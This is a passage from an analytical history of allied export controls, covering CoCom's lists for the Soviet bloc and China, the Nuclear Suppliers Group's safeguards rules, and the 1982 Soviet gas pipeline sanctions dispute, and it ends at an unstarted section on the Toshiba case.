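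The timing of changes to the lists cannot settle this dispute, because the lists grew while the allies were both frightened and dependent on aid, and shrank after the Korean armistice of July 1953, when American aid was also falling. Presidents' use of the Battle Act is better evidence, and it supports Mastanduno. A threat can work without anyone carrying it out, but each exception must have made the next threat less believable. The act did cause resentment. Hughes (1954), the American representative in Europe, reported that Norway sharply criticised it at the Consultative Group's meeting in April 1954.

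Mastanduno's case has two limits. Most of his documents come from the American government, where officials had reason to describe pressure as persuasion. Aid could also influence the allies without any threat. The Commerce Department's staff thought aid had made it easier for Europeans to go along with American policy, which would make it more a payment for joining than a penalty for staying out.

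Japan had less room to refuse than the Europeans. The US State Department (1952) told its embassies that in September 1952, months after the American occupation ended, Japan initialled an agreement to embargo everything on the international lists for China, as well as the items on the American security lists and others that the two governments would choose together.

### Shorter lists for the Soviet bloc

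By 1954 Western Europe had goods to export and wanted markets for them. Winston Churchill, then prime minister, argued that trade would ease tension with the East, and Britain proposed much shorter control lists. American officials worried that they might have to apply controls against Western Europe.

At the April meeting, members agreed to review the lists category by category and to put the changes into force together, though Britain could propose earlier release for particular items. All supported the American demand for better enforcement. Hughes credited much of the friendly reception to the talks that American diplomats had held with each government beforehand. In July the United States and Britain agreed that new items would be added to the lists no later than the agreed deletions were made. According to the US State Department (1954), Britain also promised to control its nationals'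 deals in embargoed goods located abroad. Mastanduno describes the outcome as a tacit exchange of shorter lists for stricter enforcement.

| CoCom list | Items before the 1954 revision | Items after |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo | 270 | 167 |
| Limited quantities | 80 | 23 |
| Surveillance | 124 | 62 |
| Total | 474 | 252 |

These figures are Mastanduno's, and the Commerce Department's rounded ones differ slightly. The United States, which had acted first in 1948, then cut its own list until it roughly matched the common one, adjusting its controls to what its allies would accept.

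### Stricter rules for China and Britain's exit

China faced stricter controls than the Soviet bloc. In November 1952, after China had entered the Korean War, the Consultative Group set up a separate China Committee (ChinCom). The United States embargoed all trade with China, while its allies barred a special list of goods in addition to those on the CoCom lists. The 1954 cuts did not apply to China, whose embargo list still included the international list as it stood before the cuts, according to the Joint Operating Committee's *Consolidation of International China Embargo List* (1954). Western firms could now sell the Soviet Union many goods that they could not sell to China.

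The stricter controls on China were hard to defend, since the Soviet Union could pass goods on. Members had promised to try to stop exports to Eastern Europe from undermining the China controls, but the Commerce Department's staff saw little concerted effort to do so. Japan complained that the Europeans had gained new business in Eastern Europe, some of it in goods that went on to China, while its own natural market stayed closed. In 1955 the Commerce staff predicted a concerted drive to relax the China rules once tensions in Asia eased.

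Britain eventually stopped waiting for agreement. On 20 May 1957 a minister told the Commons that if that week's talks failed, the government would have to reconsider its whole position (Hansard, 1957). Ten days later the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, announced that Britain would use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc (Hansard, 1957). Goods barred to both stayed under embargo. Exporters could immediately get licences to send China goods that needed no licence for the Soviet bloc, but goods under quantity limits had to wait for quota talks in Paris. An opposition member, Kenneth Younger, said the argument had gone on for more than three years, and that such rigidity "makes nonsense altogether of consultation".

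Lloyd expected most of the other members to follow Britain, and most did. The United States kept its embargo until 1971.

The Soviet and China lists are useful to compare because the same governments ran both in the same years. In 1954 members agreed to shorten the Soviet list, and it kept working. They could not agree to shorten the China list because the unanimity rule let the United States block any relaxation. The stricter China rules collapsed when Britain, an important supplier, abandoned them while staying in CoCom. The lists fared differently because members could change the Soviet terms as their interests changed, but not the China terms. Prior consultation does not explain the difference, since it produced both lists.

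### How well the embargo held

The embargo did well on survival and membership. The Consultative Group grew from six countries to fifteen by 1955, and CoCom lasted until 1994. Washington also made side deals with neutral suppliers such as Sweden and Switzerland.

Updating was slow but real for the Soviet list. For the China list it came only through Britain's departure.

Enforcement is harder to assess, but members built procedures and legal controls to support it. Under one procedure, the importing government certified that a listed good would come under its own export controls on arrival, and later confirmed delivery. Austria, Yugoslavia and Hong Kong, none of them full members, accepted this at least in part. A second procedure required a certificate from the original exporting country before listed goods could cross a member's territory on the way to the bloc. By early 1955 the United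 States and Britain also controlled their nationals' dealings in embargoed goods abroad, and other members were preparing to do so. Most of this evidence comes from the officials who ran the system, and the existence of these procedures does not show how many shipments got through.

The United States held itself to stricter controls than it asked of other countries. Its exports to Eastern Europe fell from about $340 million in 1947 to $6 million in 1954. But this strictness won less goodwill than might be expected. Denmark and others complained that the Americans lost little by giving up Eastern trade, while American tariffs and buy-American rules made it hard for Europeans to replace their own lost sales. By Hermalin's reasoning, such a small sacrifice was a weak signal.

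### The comparison with today's controls on China

Lind and Mastanduno compare CoCom with the controls that the United States has placed on China since 2018, and argue that control lists tend to grow even when officials intend to keep them short. Civilian and military industries overlap, so nearly any advanced product can look dangerous. Presidents use controls to punish conduct unrelated to the technology, and politicians accuse each other of being soft on the rival. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, for example, the United States pressed its partners to restrict personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

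In their account, longer lists weaken enforcement because officials must judge more licence applications and allies lose more trade for reasons they find less convincing. During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom members asked for thousands of exceptions a year, and Washington's own requests encouraged other members to ask.

The claim that control lists grow fits CoCom's first decade poorly. The common lists expanded during the Korean War and then lost almost half their items in 1954. Lind and Mastanduno themselves say that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s with a narrow embargo. The pressure to expand the lists came mostly from Washington, and the allies could block additions. The allies have no such veto over American controls on China today, so the claim may describe the present better than early CoCom. The 1954 bargain does support Lind and Mastanduno's view that short lists are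 easier to enforce.

Lind and Mastanduno also argue that the Soviet economy held back Soviet technology more than the embargo did. Soviet agents stole or bought a great deal of Western equipment, but factory managers with quotas to meet had little reason to adopt it. Chinese firms are much better at absorbing foreign technology, and Lind and Mastanduno suggest that scarcity may even be speeding up their innovation.

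CoCom had advantages that are missing today. Its members belonged to alliances against the Soviet Union, and the Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of their trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals that their industries need. CoCom's decisions also applied to every member at once, whereas Chinese firms were able to stockpile chips and lithography machines between the American controls of 2022 and the allied ones that followed. Acting first therefore does not prevent stockpiling when allies sell some of the important goods.

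One response to these problems is to rebuild a formal committee. In 2022 the export control specialists Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein proposed a successor to CoCom, arguing that the joint response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made one possible. Lind and Mastanduno accept that a new committee might make controls more uniform and easier to enforce, but they oppose it because it would force governments to choose openly between Washington and Beijing, and some, such as South Korea, might refuse. Their objection is plausible, but without a committee the United States is left negotiating with one government at a time, a method American officials gave up in 1949.

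Mastanduno is less pessimistic about the controls themselves. In *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, a Texas National Security Review interview with both authors, he says controls are worth the effort if the list stays short and governments expect only modest results. He is more worried about whether the United States will be consistent. He says the Trump administration told allies what they must restrict, then offered China looser controls on software and AI in return for critical minerals and purchases of American soybeans. Allies objected that Washington could not make agreements with them and then cut a side deal.

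## Nuclear suppliers, 1971–2011

CoCom's members wanted to keep goods from the Soviet Union. States that sell nuclear reactors and fuel worried instead that a buyer would use them to make a bomb, and the Soviet government shared that worry. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for weapons. Spent fuel contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract for new fuel or for a bomb. Exporters therefore ask buyers to accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the buyer's records and inspects its sites to detect missing material.

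The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. It also forbids members to sell such states nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing it, without safeguards. The treaty does not specify the equipment, so fifteen supplier states met informally between 1971 and 1974 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a list. Officials call the Zangger Committee's list a trigger list because selling an item on it triggers the demand for safeguards.

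The committee's list left out technology, and France, a large exporter that had refused to sign the treaty, stayed outside the committee. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), American officials warned in March 1974 that other suppliers might ignore the list if they feared France would sell the same items without safeguards. Two months later India exploded a nuclear device. A Canadian reactor had helped make the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

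### Secret talks in London

Kissinger chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters over a large public conference, and the United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. By December 1974 the British, Canadians and Soviets had accepted. The West Germans would come only if all the key suppliers did, so their attendance depended on France, and the Japanese had not replied. A French refusal could have left three of the seven suppliers out of the talks.

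French officials did not want more countries to have the bomb. But they feared that poorer countries would see France as joining a cartel of nuclear "haves", or that the other suppliers would outnumber France and make it look like a renegade. They also told the British that they did not want a CoCom for nuclear technology, according to British archives cited in *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025). The foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, asked for assurances that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be confidential. Kissinger agreed in April 1975, and the seven governments met in London later that month.

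Secret meetings let French diplomats refuse one proposal, accept another and still tell developing countries that France pursued its own policy. If France had vetoed an agreement at a public conference, everyone would have known which country had stopped it.

In October 1975 the Financial Times reported on the state of the secret talks, and a British official complained that the article could cost the group French cooperation. More leaks followed, and the group was suspected of being a secret cartel. In September 1977 the members agreed to publish their guidelines, and the IAEA published them in February 1978 on behalf of fifteen governments.

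Under the guidelines, a buyer had to accept safeguards on what it bought, protect its material from theft and promise not to make nuclear explosives. An imported enrichment plant could not enrich uranium above 20 percent without the supplier's consent. Suppliers were to consult each other about sensitive cases and use restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, but each decided how much restraint to use. In March 1976 Sauvagnargues told Kissinger that selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant was in keeping with the London principles, according to the U.S. State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. France gave up the sale after sustained American pressure, and Stewart writes that it told Pakistan so in March 1977.

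### Why the guidelines left out full-scope safeguards

Suppose a country buys one reactor from abroad and builds another itself. If the supplier requires safeguards only on what it sells, inspectors visit the imported reactor, and the country can make plutonium for a bomb in the one it built. Full-scope safeguards close this gap by covering all nuclear sites and material in the country. States without nuclear weapons accept them when they join the NPT, so an exporter that requires them loses business only with countries outside the treaty.

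Canada pressed hard for this condition in September 1975. Britain had estimated that summer that four of the seven suppliers favoured it and that two more would agree if France did. The French refused because the condition would have imposed the duties of a treaty they had declined to sign. The first American proposal had included the substance of the idea, but Kissinger would not risk losing France over it, and Canada gave way.

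The British suggested a compromise based on a principle they called contamination. Any plant through which safeguarded material passed would itself come under safeguards. The French offered a narrower version that covered material made in exported plants, and said it would achieve nearly what the Canadians wanted. In the end, France agreed only that the group could consider full-scope safeguards later.

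The group left out the condition so that France would join, and West Germany came in with France. Keeping France in became harder after President Carter took office in 1977 and American diplomats began lobbying for full-scope safeguards, which France and West Germany opposed. French officials talked of leaving, then argued that the group had finished its work and needed no more meetings. Carter had meanwhile started an international study of reactor fuel. Joseph Nye, the official responsible for Carter's non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had put the question off indefinitely. The full group did not meet again until 1991.

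As early as 1976, British officials knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices with many industrial uses. Some high-frequency models can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but no trigger list covered inverters. In October 1978 the British government decided to control them itself and began asking other countries that made them to do the same. Stewart argues that a working suppliers' group would probably have been the main forum for such controls. But the British also avoided the group because they were wary of drawing the Soviet Union into a dispute with Pakistan, and regular meetings would not have removed that worry.

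### The American law of 1978

In March 1978, a few weeks after the IAEA published the guidelines, the United States on its own adopted the condition the group had left out, full-scope safeguards. The U.S. Congress' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (1978) applied this condition to significant American nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons and required the president to renegotiate existing cooperation agreements. The new terms would give the United States a say over reprocessing any fuel used in an American-built reactor, whoever had supplied it.

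The United States then had agreements with 25 countries, the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body. American negotiators began with the partners most likely to agree, hoping to build a record of success. Three years later the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) that they had completed new terms with only Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA. None was a serious proliferation concern. Agreements with 17 countries and Euratom remained unchanged.

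The dispute with Euratom was the most heated. Its agreements, made between 1958 and 1960, did not give Washington control over all reprocessing of American fuel. The act allowed exports to continue if Euratom agreed within a month to renegotiate. Euratom refused, and American nuclear exports to the Community stopped. In July 1978 Euratom offered to "discuss" the agreements, provided that talks on reprocessing waited until Carter's fuel study was over. The Americans accepted and exports resumed.

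The export cut-off lasted only a few months and achieved very little. In February 1981 Euratom had still not agreed to anything it would call negotiations, and the president extended its exemption for another year. GAO concluded that the European case cast doubt on using export bans to get reluctant partners to negotiate. It wanted Congress to end the yearly review, which mostly reminded the Europeans of the dispute.

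Washington later offered Euratom and Japan approval for reprocessing for up to 30 years at a time, but Euratom was unenthusiastic even about that, according to *Atomic rumblings*. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) calls the history of these controls up to 1996 two decades of "systematic dismantling". Euratom's *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996) replaced the disputed texts eighteen years after the cut-off.

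Other suppliers also won some orders that the act kept American firms from filling. Combustion Engineering, an American firm, was a leading contender to supply Argentina with a reactor vessel and parts, but Argentina had not accepted full-scope safeguards. While the two governments looked for a solution, a German firm won the order. American industry officials put the loss at $60 million and 200 jobs for three years.

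GAO could not determine how much trade the United States lost overall because of the 1978 act. The market was shrinking, and American firms still won four of the twelve power reactors sold worldwide in the three years after the act passed. Customers already had reasons to look elsewhere, and the act confirmed their doubts about American reliability. According to Squassoni's *Looking Back*, in 1974 the United States had stopped taking new enrichment orders and made some existing contracts conditional. Brazil soon turned to West Germany for a complete set of fuel technology.

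### Fuel for Tarapur

The most awkward contract was with India. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply enriched uranium for the Tarapur power station, north of Bombay, until 1993, and India was to use no other enriched uranium there, according to the Indian Parliament (1981). India refused full-scope safeguards, so under the 1978 act the United States could no longer continue supplying the station. In late 1980 it approved two final shipments, but only one arrived.

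In October 1982, India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, explained the nuclear fuel dispute with the United States to the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 1982). India held that a 1978 American law could not alter a 1963 agreement. The Americans answered that Congress would not accept this, and India warned that it might have to abrogate the agreement. In July 1982, Washington proposed that France supply the fuel instead, with the 1963 terms otherwise unchanged.

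India accepted, then found that the French wanted some safeguards to continue after 1993. Rao said India would not agree. The two sides evidently settled the matter, because French fuel reached India in May 1983.

The United States, which had imposed the control, arranged for France to sell India the fuel. This complied with the act because no American uranium went to India. France broke no rule, since the published guidelines required safeguards only on what a supplier sold. The arrangement did help Washington keep inspectors at Tarapur, where the safeguards rested on the 1963 agreement and inspectors might have lost their access if India had abandoned it. But India made none of the concessions the act was meant to obtain. Squassoni notes that Tarapur never stopped for lack of fuel, because China and then Russia supplied it after France.

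### The agreement of 1992

France stopped supplying uranium to India in 1993 and would extend the arrangement only if India joined the NPT (Down To Earth, *France stops supply of uranium*, 1993). By then France and the rest of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had accepted full-scope safeguards as a condition of sale. In Warsaw in April 1992, the group's members agreed to require these safeguards for all significant new nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. They also adopted a list of some 65 dual-use items (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1992). They allowed exceptions for safety and let existing contracts stand, but presumed that governments would bring those contracts into line. The suppliers adopted the main condition the United States had set in 1978, but did not try to impose it on old agreements as the United States had.

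Squassoni writes that the 1992 decision can be seen as a major success of the American law, though she adds that other suppliers followed only after the shock of Iraq's programme. If the law helped bring about the decision, a state that acts first may persuade the others after a long wait. But if the suppliers were responding to Iraq, they might have agreed at the same time without any American law.

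The order of events gives the law some support. West Germany told Britain before the 1990 treaty conference that it would probably adopt the condition itself, according to the Nonpro Archive's *Page 37 from FCO 177-779* (2023), which summarises a British file. By October 1991 Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had adopted it, Italy intended to, and Germany was proposing to add it to the guidelines, according to the archive's *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023). Stewart thinks the Warsaw decision was relatively easy because most members already had such a rule. British officials said the national rules varied and governments had applied them inconsistently.

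It is harder to show that these governments were following the American example. Canada was already withholding uranium from buyers without full-scope safeguards in 1977, a year before the act. The United States failed to persuade the 1980 conference on the NPT to endorse the condition. The German official who described his government's plans to adopt it said that Germany already demanded strict safeguards, so the change would cost its exporters little. By 1981, 112 states without nuclear weapons had joined the treaty, and each new member accepted full-scope safeguards anyway. This reduced π, the profit a supplier would lose by joining the control.

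Iraq explains the suppliers' reforms less well than its place in the story suggests. It had belonged to the NPT since 1969 and had already accepted full-scope safeguards, but it hid its weapons work from the inspectors. Requiring full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, as the suppliers did in 1992, would therefore not have blocked a single sale to Iraq. The dual-use list responded much more directly to Iraq's purchases. Yet Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on the list, denied that Iraq's actions had suddenly revealed the problem, though he credited the Gulf War with helping the suppliers to agree early. Planning for the group's return had also begun before the war. Stewart cites a British file, dated 4 January 1991, on the group's membership.

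France's change of position mattered most for full-scope safeguards. France had been the main obstacle since 1975, and its objection rested on its refusal to join the NPT. By March 1991 it was ready to accept the condition. That June it announced that it would sign the treaty, and it acceded in August 1992. Stewart attributes the change to the end of the Cold War, the discovery of Iraq's programme and French plans for disarmament initiatives, which would have lacked credibility from a country outside the treaty. Iraq therefore had an indirect influence, as one of several reasons for the French change.

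The American law probably contributed less. By 1992 the United States had refused such sales for more than a decade, so no supplier had to fear that American firms would take the orders it gave up. Suppliers elsewhere never adopted other parts of the act. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, notes that most other suppliers still use the group's looser guidelines as their conditions for cooperation.

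The new rule had its first test of enforcement in 1994, when other members worried that Russia was breaking its commitments by supplying India with a nuclear power plant and enriched uranium. Even so, the rule restricted India more than the American cut-off had. Tarapur had kept running under the American law, but Squassoni writes that India later ran short of uranium because of the 1992 decision and had to operate some of its reactors well below capacity. This is about the closest the history comes to a comparison of one country acting alone and suppliers acting together against the same buyer, although India's own limited supply of uranium also contributed to the shortage.

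### From a ban to criteria

The Warsaw meeting did not change the 1970s guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing, under which suppliers promised restraint. In February 2004, after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's sales of centrifuge technology had come to light, President George W. Bush proposed a much stricter rule. The group's members would refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment and technology to any state that did not already have full-scale, working plants.

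This would have permanently divided countries into those with the technology and those barred from buying it, a kind of discrimination that French diplomats had objected to thirty years earlier. Under the consensus rule, any member that might want its own plant could block the ban. When Squassoni wrote in 2008, the members were instead discussing criteria for buyers, which they agreed on in 2011. A buyer must belong to the NPT, be in good standing with the inspectors and have full-scope safeguards. It must also accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, or, for the time being, a regional inspection arrangement, an alternative that accommodated Argentina and Brazil.

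Consulting first took seven years and produced a weaker rule than Bush had asked for. But every member accepted the rule, and no partner cut off cooperation or lost a contract in the process. The United States sometimes got stricter commitments from a single buyer. In 2008 the United Arab Emirates declared that it would forgo enrichment and reprocessing, and it reached a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States.

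### An exception for India

While that discussion dragged on, the United States asked the group to relax its main condition for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. On 18 July 2005 Bush promised to work for full civil nuclear cooperation with India and to ask Congress to change American law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2010). India was still outside the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. Congress passed the necessary waiver in 2006.

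Because the United States had cut off fuel to Tarapur, it had to concede more to India for cooperation a quarter of a century later. India asked for help in building a fuel reserve, a supply agreement with the IAEA and an American promise to find other suppliers if Washington cut it off again. It also reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if supplies stopped, which observers took to mean that India might withdraw its own reactors from safeguards.

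The suppliers' rules still restricted nuclear trade with India, so the Bush administration needed the group's consent. In September 2008 the members exempted India from some of the guidelines at the administration's request. Congress approved the bilateral agreement within weeks, and it took effect on 6 December, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States had settled the main terms with India three years before the group decided, leaving the other members to accept or block an agreement they had not negotiated. Several stood to gain, since the exemption let all members sell to India, and France and Russia had both supplied fuel for Tarapur.

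In 1957 Britain could not get agreement to ease the China embargo, so it left the embargo. In 2008 the United States did get agreement to exempt India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule requiring full-scope safeguards, and the group kept its members and its rule for everyone else. But the exemption was a reversal for Washington, which for thirty years had told other suppliers to forgo sales to countries that refused these safeguards. It dropped the demand for India just when, as Squassoni observes, the restrictions had begun to hurt. Pakistan, which had also stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), received no exemption. Both countries have since applied to join the group. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, its members have refused them because neither belongs to the NPT.

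## The Soviet gas pipeline and the Toshiba case, 1981–1988

In 1978 the United States stopped nuclear exports to Europe to make Euratom renegotiate its agreements, and resumed them within months. In 1982 it again tried to compel many of the same governments, this time over equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and they ordered their companies to disobey the United States.

The Soviet Union planned to lay about 3,000 miles of pipe from the Urengoi field in Siberia and to sell Western Europe another 40 billion cubic metres of gas a year. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a briefing for Congress, explained why the allies disagreed about the project. European governments wanted to rely less on OPEC oil, and their struggling steel and machinery firms wanted the orders. The Reagan administration feared that Moscow could threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis and would spend the earnings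 on Western technology.

President Reagan raised these objections with the West German chancellor in April 1981 and with the other Western leaders at the Ottawa summit in July. He did not get their agreement, and in November the German utility Ruhrgas signed its contract for the gas.

### From an American ban to a foreign one

On 13 December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law and began arresting leaders of the trade union Solidarity. According to *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019), NATO had prepared joint sanctions in case the Soviet Union invaded Poland, but had no plan for repression by the Polish government. The European allies wanted time to establish what part Moscow had played. On 29 December Reagan announced sanctions on the Soviet Union, after reportedly giving the Europeans five hours' notice. The sanctions included a ban on selling it American equipment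 for transporting and refining oil and gas.

European firms were building the compressors to push gas through the pipeline, and they all relied on rotors patented by the American company General Electric. The ban cost General Electric $175 million in sales of rotors and other parts. But a French firm, Alsthom-Atlantique, held a licence from General Electric to make the rotors. Caterpillar, another American company, lost its sales of pipelaying machines, and in February 1982 the Japanese government's export bank announced that Komatsu could complete a sale of similar machines.

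Washington asked its allies not to fill such gaps, and they made promises that required little of them. West Germany pledged not to undermine the sanctions, but its economics minister, Otto Lambsdorff, then told the cabinet that the pledge covered only new contracts in which an American firm was the main contractor. General Electric was a subcontractor on the German compressors, so work on them could continue. In March the European Community cut its imports from the Soviet Union by about $150 million.

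Reagan had put off deciding whether to extend the ban to foreign firms, and the State Department offered to leave the pipeline contracts alone if the Europeans made credit more expensive for the Soviet Union. By May the OECD, the organisation of rich market economies, had raised the interest rate on Soviet loans. France agreed to press for further limits on credit in return for American support for the franc. According to Nephew, the Defense Department and the National Security Council refused to endorse any deal that spared the pipeline, and Reagan did not honour the understanding on the franc. President Mitterrand then announced that France would do no more. On 18 June Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made oil and gas equipment under American licences.

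Washington dropped its offer after the allies had partly met its conditions, which gave them reason to doubt the next offer.

### A claim over French and British factories

The June rule applied, for example, to a French company that had bought the drawings for a rotor from an American firm years before and was still paying royalties on them. The company needed Washington's permission to ship that rotor from France to the Soviet Union, even if it had signed its Soviet contract before the sanctions began. It also needed permission if it had once promised in its licence to follow American export rules. The United States claims similar authority over foreign chipmaking tools today.

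In its formal protest, the European Community (1982) called the rule unlawful. A state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do, and the rule fitted neither principle. The International Court of Justice had held that a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office, so an American-owned firm in France was French. Goods and technology had no nationality. The Community also noted that American law protected American companies from being drawn into other countries' boycotts. Washington had issued the rule under its foreign policy powers, not its national security powers, which made it harder to argue that the allies had to obey for their own safety.

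### Orders from two governments

Companies at first moved to comply, since many valued their American business more than the Soviet orders, but their governments took the choice away from them. On 22 July France ordered its firms to deliver on schedule. Two days later Italy declared that Italian contracts would stand, and on 3 August Britain used a 1980 law against foreign trade restrictions to order four companies to honour theirs. Nephew uses Lisa Martin's phrase "negative bandwagoning" for this, because each government that defied Washington made it easier for the next to do so.

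Dresser France faced the most directly conflicting orders. Its parent company in Dallas told it to stop work on 21 compressors for the Soviet Union, while the French industry ministry invoked a 1959 requisition law and told it to finish them. When a freighter left Le Havre in late August with the first three, the Commerce Department barred Dresser France and the state-owned firm Creusot-Loire from receiving any American goods, services or technology.

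Within days four senior American officials, including the secretaries of state and commerce, advised Reagan to soften the penalties. The next firms to ship, in Italy, Britain and West Germany, lost access only to American oil and gas equipment and technology. The penalty shrank as more firms defied the ban, because each punishment also hurt the American companies that owned or supplied those firms. In late September the House of Representatives passed a bill that, as amended, would end the controls only if the president certified that the Soviet Union was not using forced labour on the affected projects.

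The administration estimated that its controls would delay the pipeline by up to two years. Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told a Senate subcommittee in July that significant delay was unlikely because the Soviet Union could use its own turbines along with the European ones available to it. In early September, Soviet officials reported that a Leningrad factory had assembled the first of the large turbines they needed.

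### What Washington got for lifting the ban

By November the allies had drafted a joint paper on trade with the Soviet Union. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Meeting regarding the Allied Agreement on East-West Trade and Poland-related Sanctions* (1982), record that George Shultz, the new secretary of state, said the sanctions had focused the allies' attention. But he said the Soviets would finish the pipeline anyway, and keeping the ban until then would look like failure. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, thought the allies would not have moved without the pain of the sanctions. But he described the paper as basically "an agreement to consider an agreement", apart from a promise to sign no new gas contracts while the studies continued.

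That promise had exceptions. Shultz reported that several governments wanted written assurances that contracts they were already considering would not count as new. The United States insisted that it might still need to act alone, and it refused to let the paper include a joint study of whether its extraterritorial controls were legal.

Weinberger wanted only to suspend the June rule until the studies produced firm commitments, but Reagan cancelled both the December and June measures. The White House's *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982) explains that he did so "on the expectation of" such commitments, which he hoped to have by the following May.

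In his radio address of 13 November, Reagan said that the allied agreement had made the sanctions unnecessary (Reagan Library, 1982). But the day before, he had written to Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, that his decision on the sanctions was a "separate" one (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, 1982). The British and French foreign ministers also said publicly that Washington had acted unilaterally. Over the next six months, European firms signed contracts worth $1.5 billion with the Soviet Union.

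The original ban lasted less than eleven months and the extension less than five. No ally adopted the pipeline ban. Reagan told his advisers that the administration should say publicly that it would have preferred an agreement with the allies before imposing sanctions. He had already tried and failed to get one at three summits.

### Grain for the Soviet Union

When Washington asked the Europeans to give up sales to the Soviet Union, they could point out that Reagan had lifted the grain embargo in April 1981. President Carter had imposed it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Reagan had promised in his campaign to end it. Cyrus Vance, Carter's former secretary of state, warned at the time that lifting it "raises some question about our constancy" and thought it would weaken American credibility with allies if they had to agree on measures over Poland, according to Papers Past's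 *Reagan's grain decision still mystifies*. Poland came under martial law seven months after the embargo ended.

On 30 July 1982, six weeks after extending the pipeline ban, Reagan authorised talks on prolonging the Soviet grain agreement for a year and perhaps selling more. American farm exports to the Soviet Union had reached $1.57 billion the year before, according to a news report in the Bentley Historical Library. The orders that General Electric and Caterpillar were known to have lost were worth about a sixth of that. The pipeline ban did cost the United States money, but the country protected its largest trade with the Soviet Union while asking Europeans to give up some of theirs.

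Reagan defended the difference in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1982). He said that other countries had supplied the grain that American farmers withheld in 1980, and that farmers should not bear the burden alone. He added that buying grain used up Soviet hard currency, whereas the pipeline would earn it. The first argument was weaker in 1982 than in 1980. In a paper held by the Reagan Library, National Security Council staff estimated that the Soviet Union would need to import at least 40 to 50 million tonnes of grain over the coming year and could get only 30 million from suppliers other than the United States. Washington was therefore withholding turbine parts that the Soviets could partly replace while selling grain that they could not get elsewhere.

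The same paper warned that the grain decision could damage the credibility of American requests for allied restraint. According to the paper, the allies would generally accept a plain one-year extension, but Reagan also allowed talks on additional sales. The Europeans had other reasons to doubt that Washington would share the burden. In June it had announced stiff duties on European steel. In 1981, at Reagan's request, the Japanese prime minister had agreed that Komatsu would hold back a sale of pipelayers, and ten days later the Commerce Department licensed Caterpillar to sell the Soviets the same kind of machine. Hardt and Gold note that the licence barred the use of Caterpillar's machines on the export pipeline.

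### Did the quarrel strengthen CoCom?

CoCom became stronger in the 1980s. A National Academies panel of experts described the changes in its 1987 report, *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. Ministers met in January 1982, for the first time in 25 years, and again in 1983 and 1985. Members added machine tools, robotics, software and semiconductor manufacturing equipment to the control list. They also admitted Spain, improved the Paris headquarters, tightened some of their licensing and enforcement, and formed a group of military experts to advise them. The panel thought Washington could rely on CoCom much more confidently than it could a few years earlier.

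Weinberger's remark about the pain of the sanctions suggests that the quarrel deserves some credit for the improvements in CoCom, but the dates do not fit well. At the Ottawa summit, five months before martial law in Poland, Reagan had already persuaded the allies to hold the first ministerial meeting. That meeting launched the review of the list while the pipeline ban still covered only American firms. Shultz told his colleagues in November 1982 that the CoCom improvements were already under way, and Weinberger agreed that the paper's commitments on CoCom contained nothing new.

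The additions to the list support the same conclusion. Washington had proposed adding oil and gas equipment after martial law, and sought controls on it again in the studies that followed the ban, but the panel names no such equipment among the additions. Members did settle a ten-year dispute over computers by taking the less powerful ones off the list. As in 1954, they accepted stricter rules on a narrower range of goods.

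The panel wrote that the revival came from a shared view of the Soviet military threat and happened despite the uproar over the pipeline. The November paper may have added some urgency to work that had already begun, but the evidence does not show that it did more.

The quarrel also did lasting harm. In every country the panel visited, officials and businesspeople strongly opposed American controls on re-exports, and foreign firms often ignored the requirement to ask Washington's permission. In 1986 the European Parliament advised member states to pass laws like the British one that had blocked the pipeline rule. American firms found it harder to sell to European companies that feared another embargo.

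### Milling machines for Leningrad

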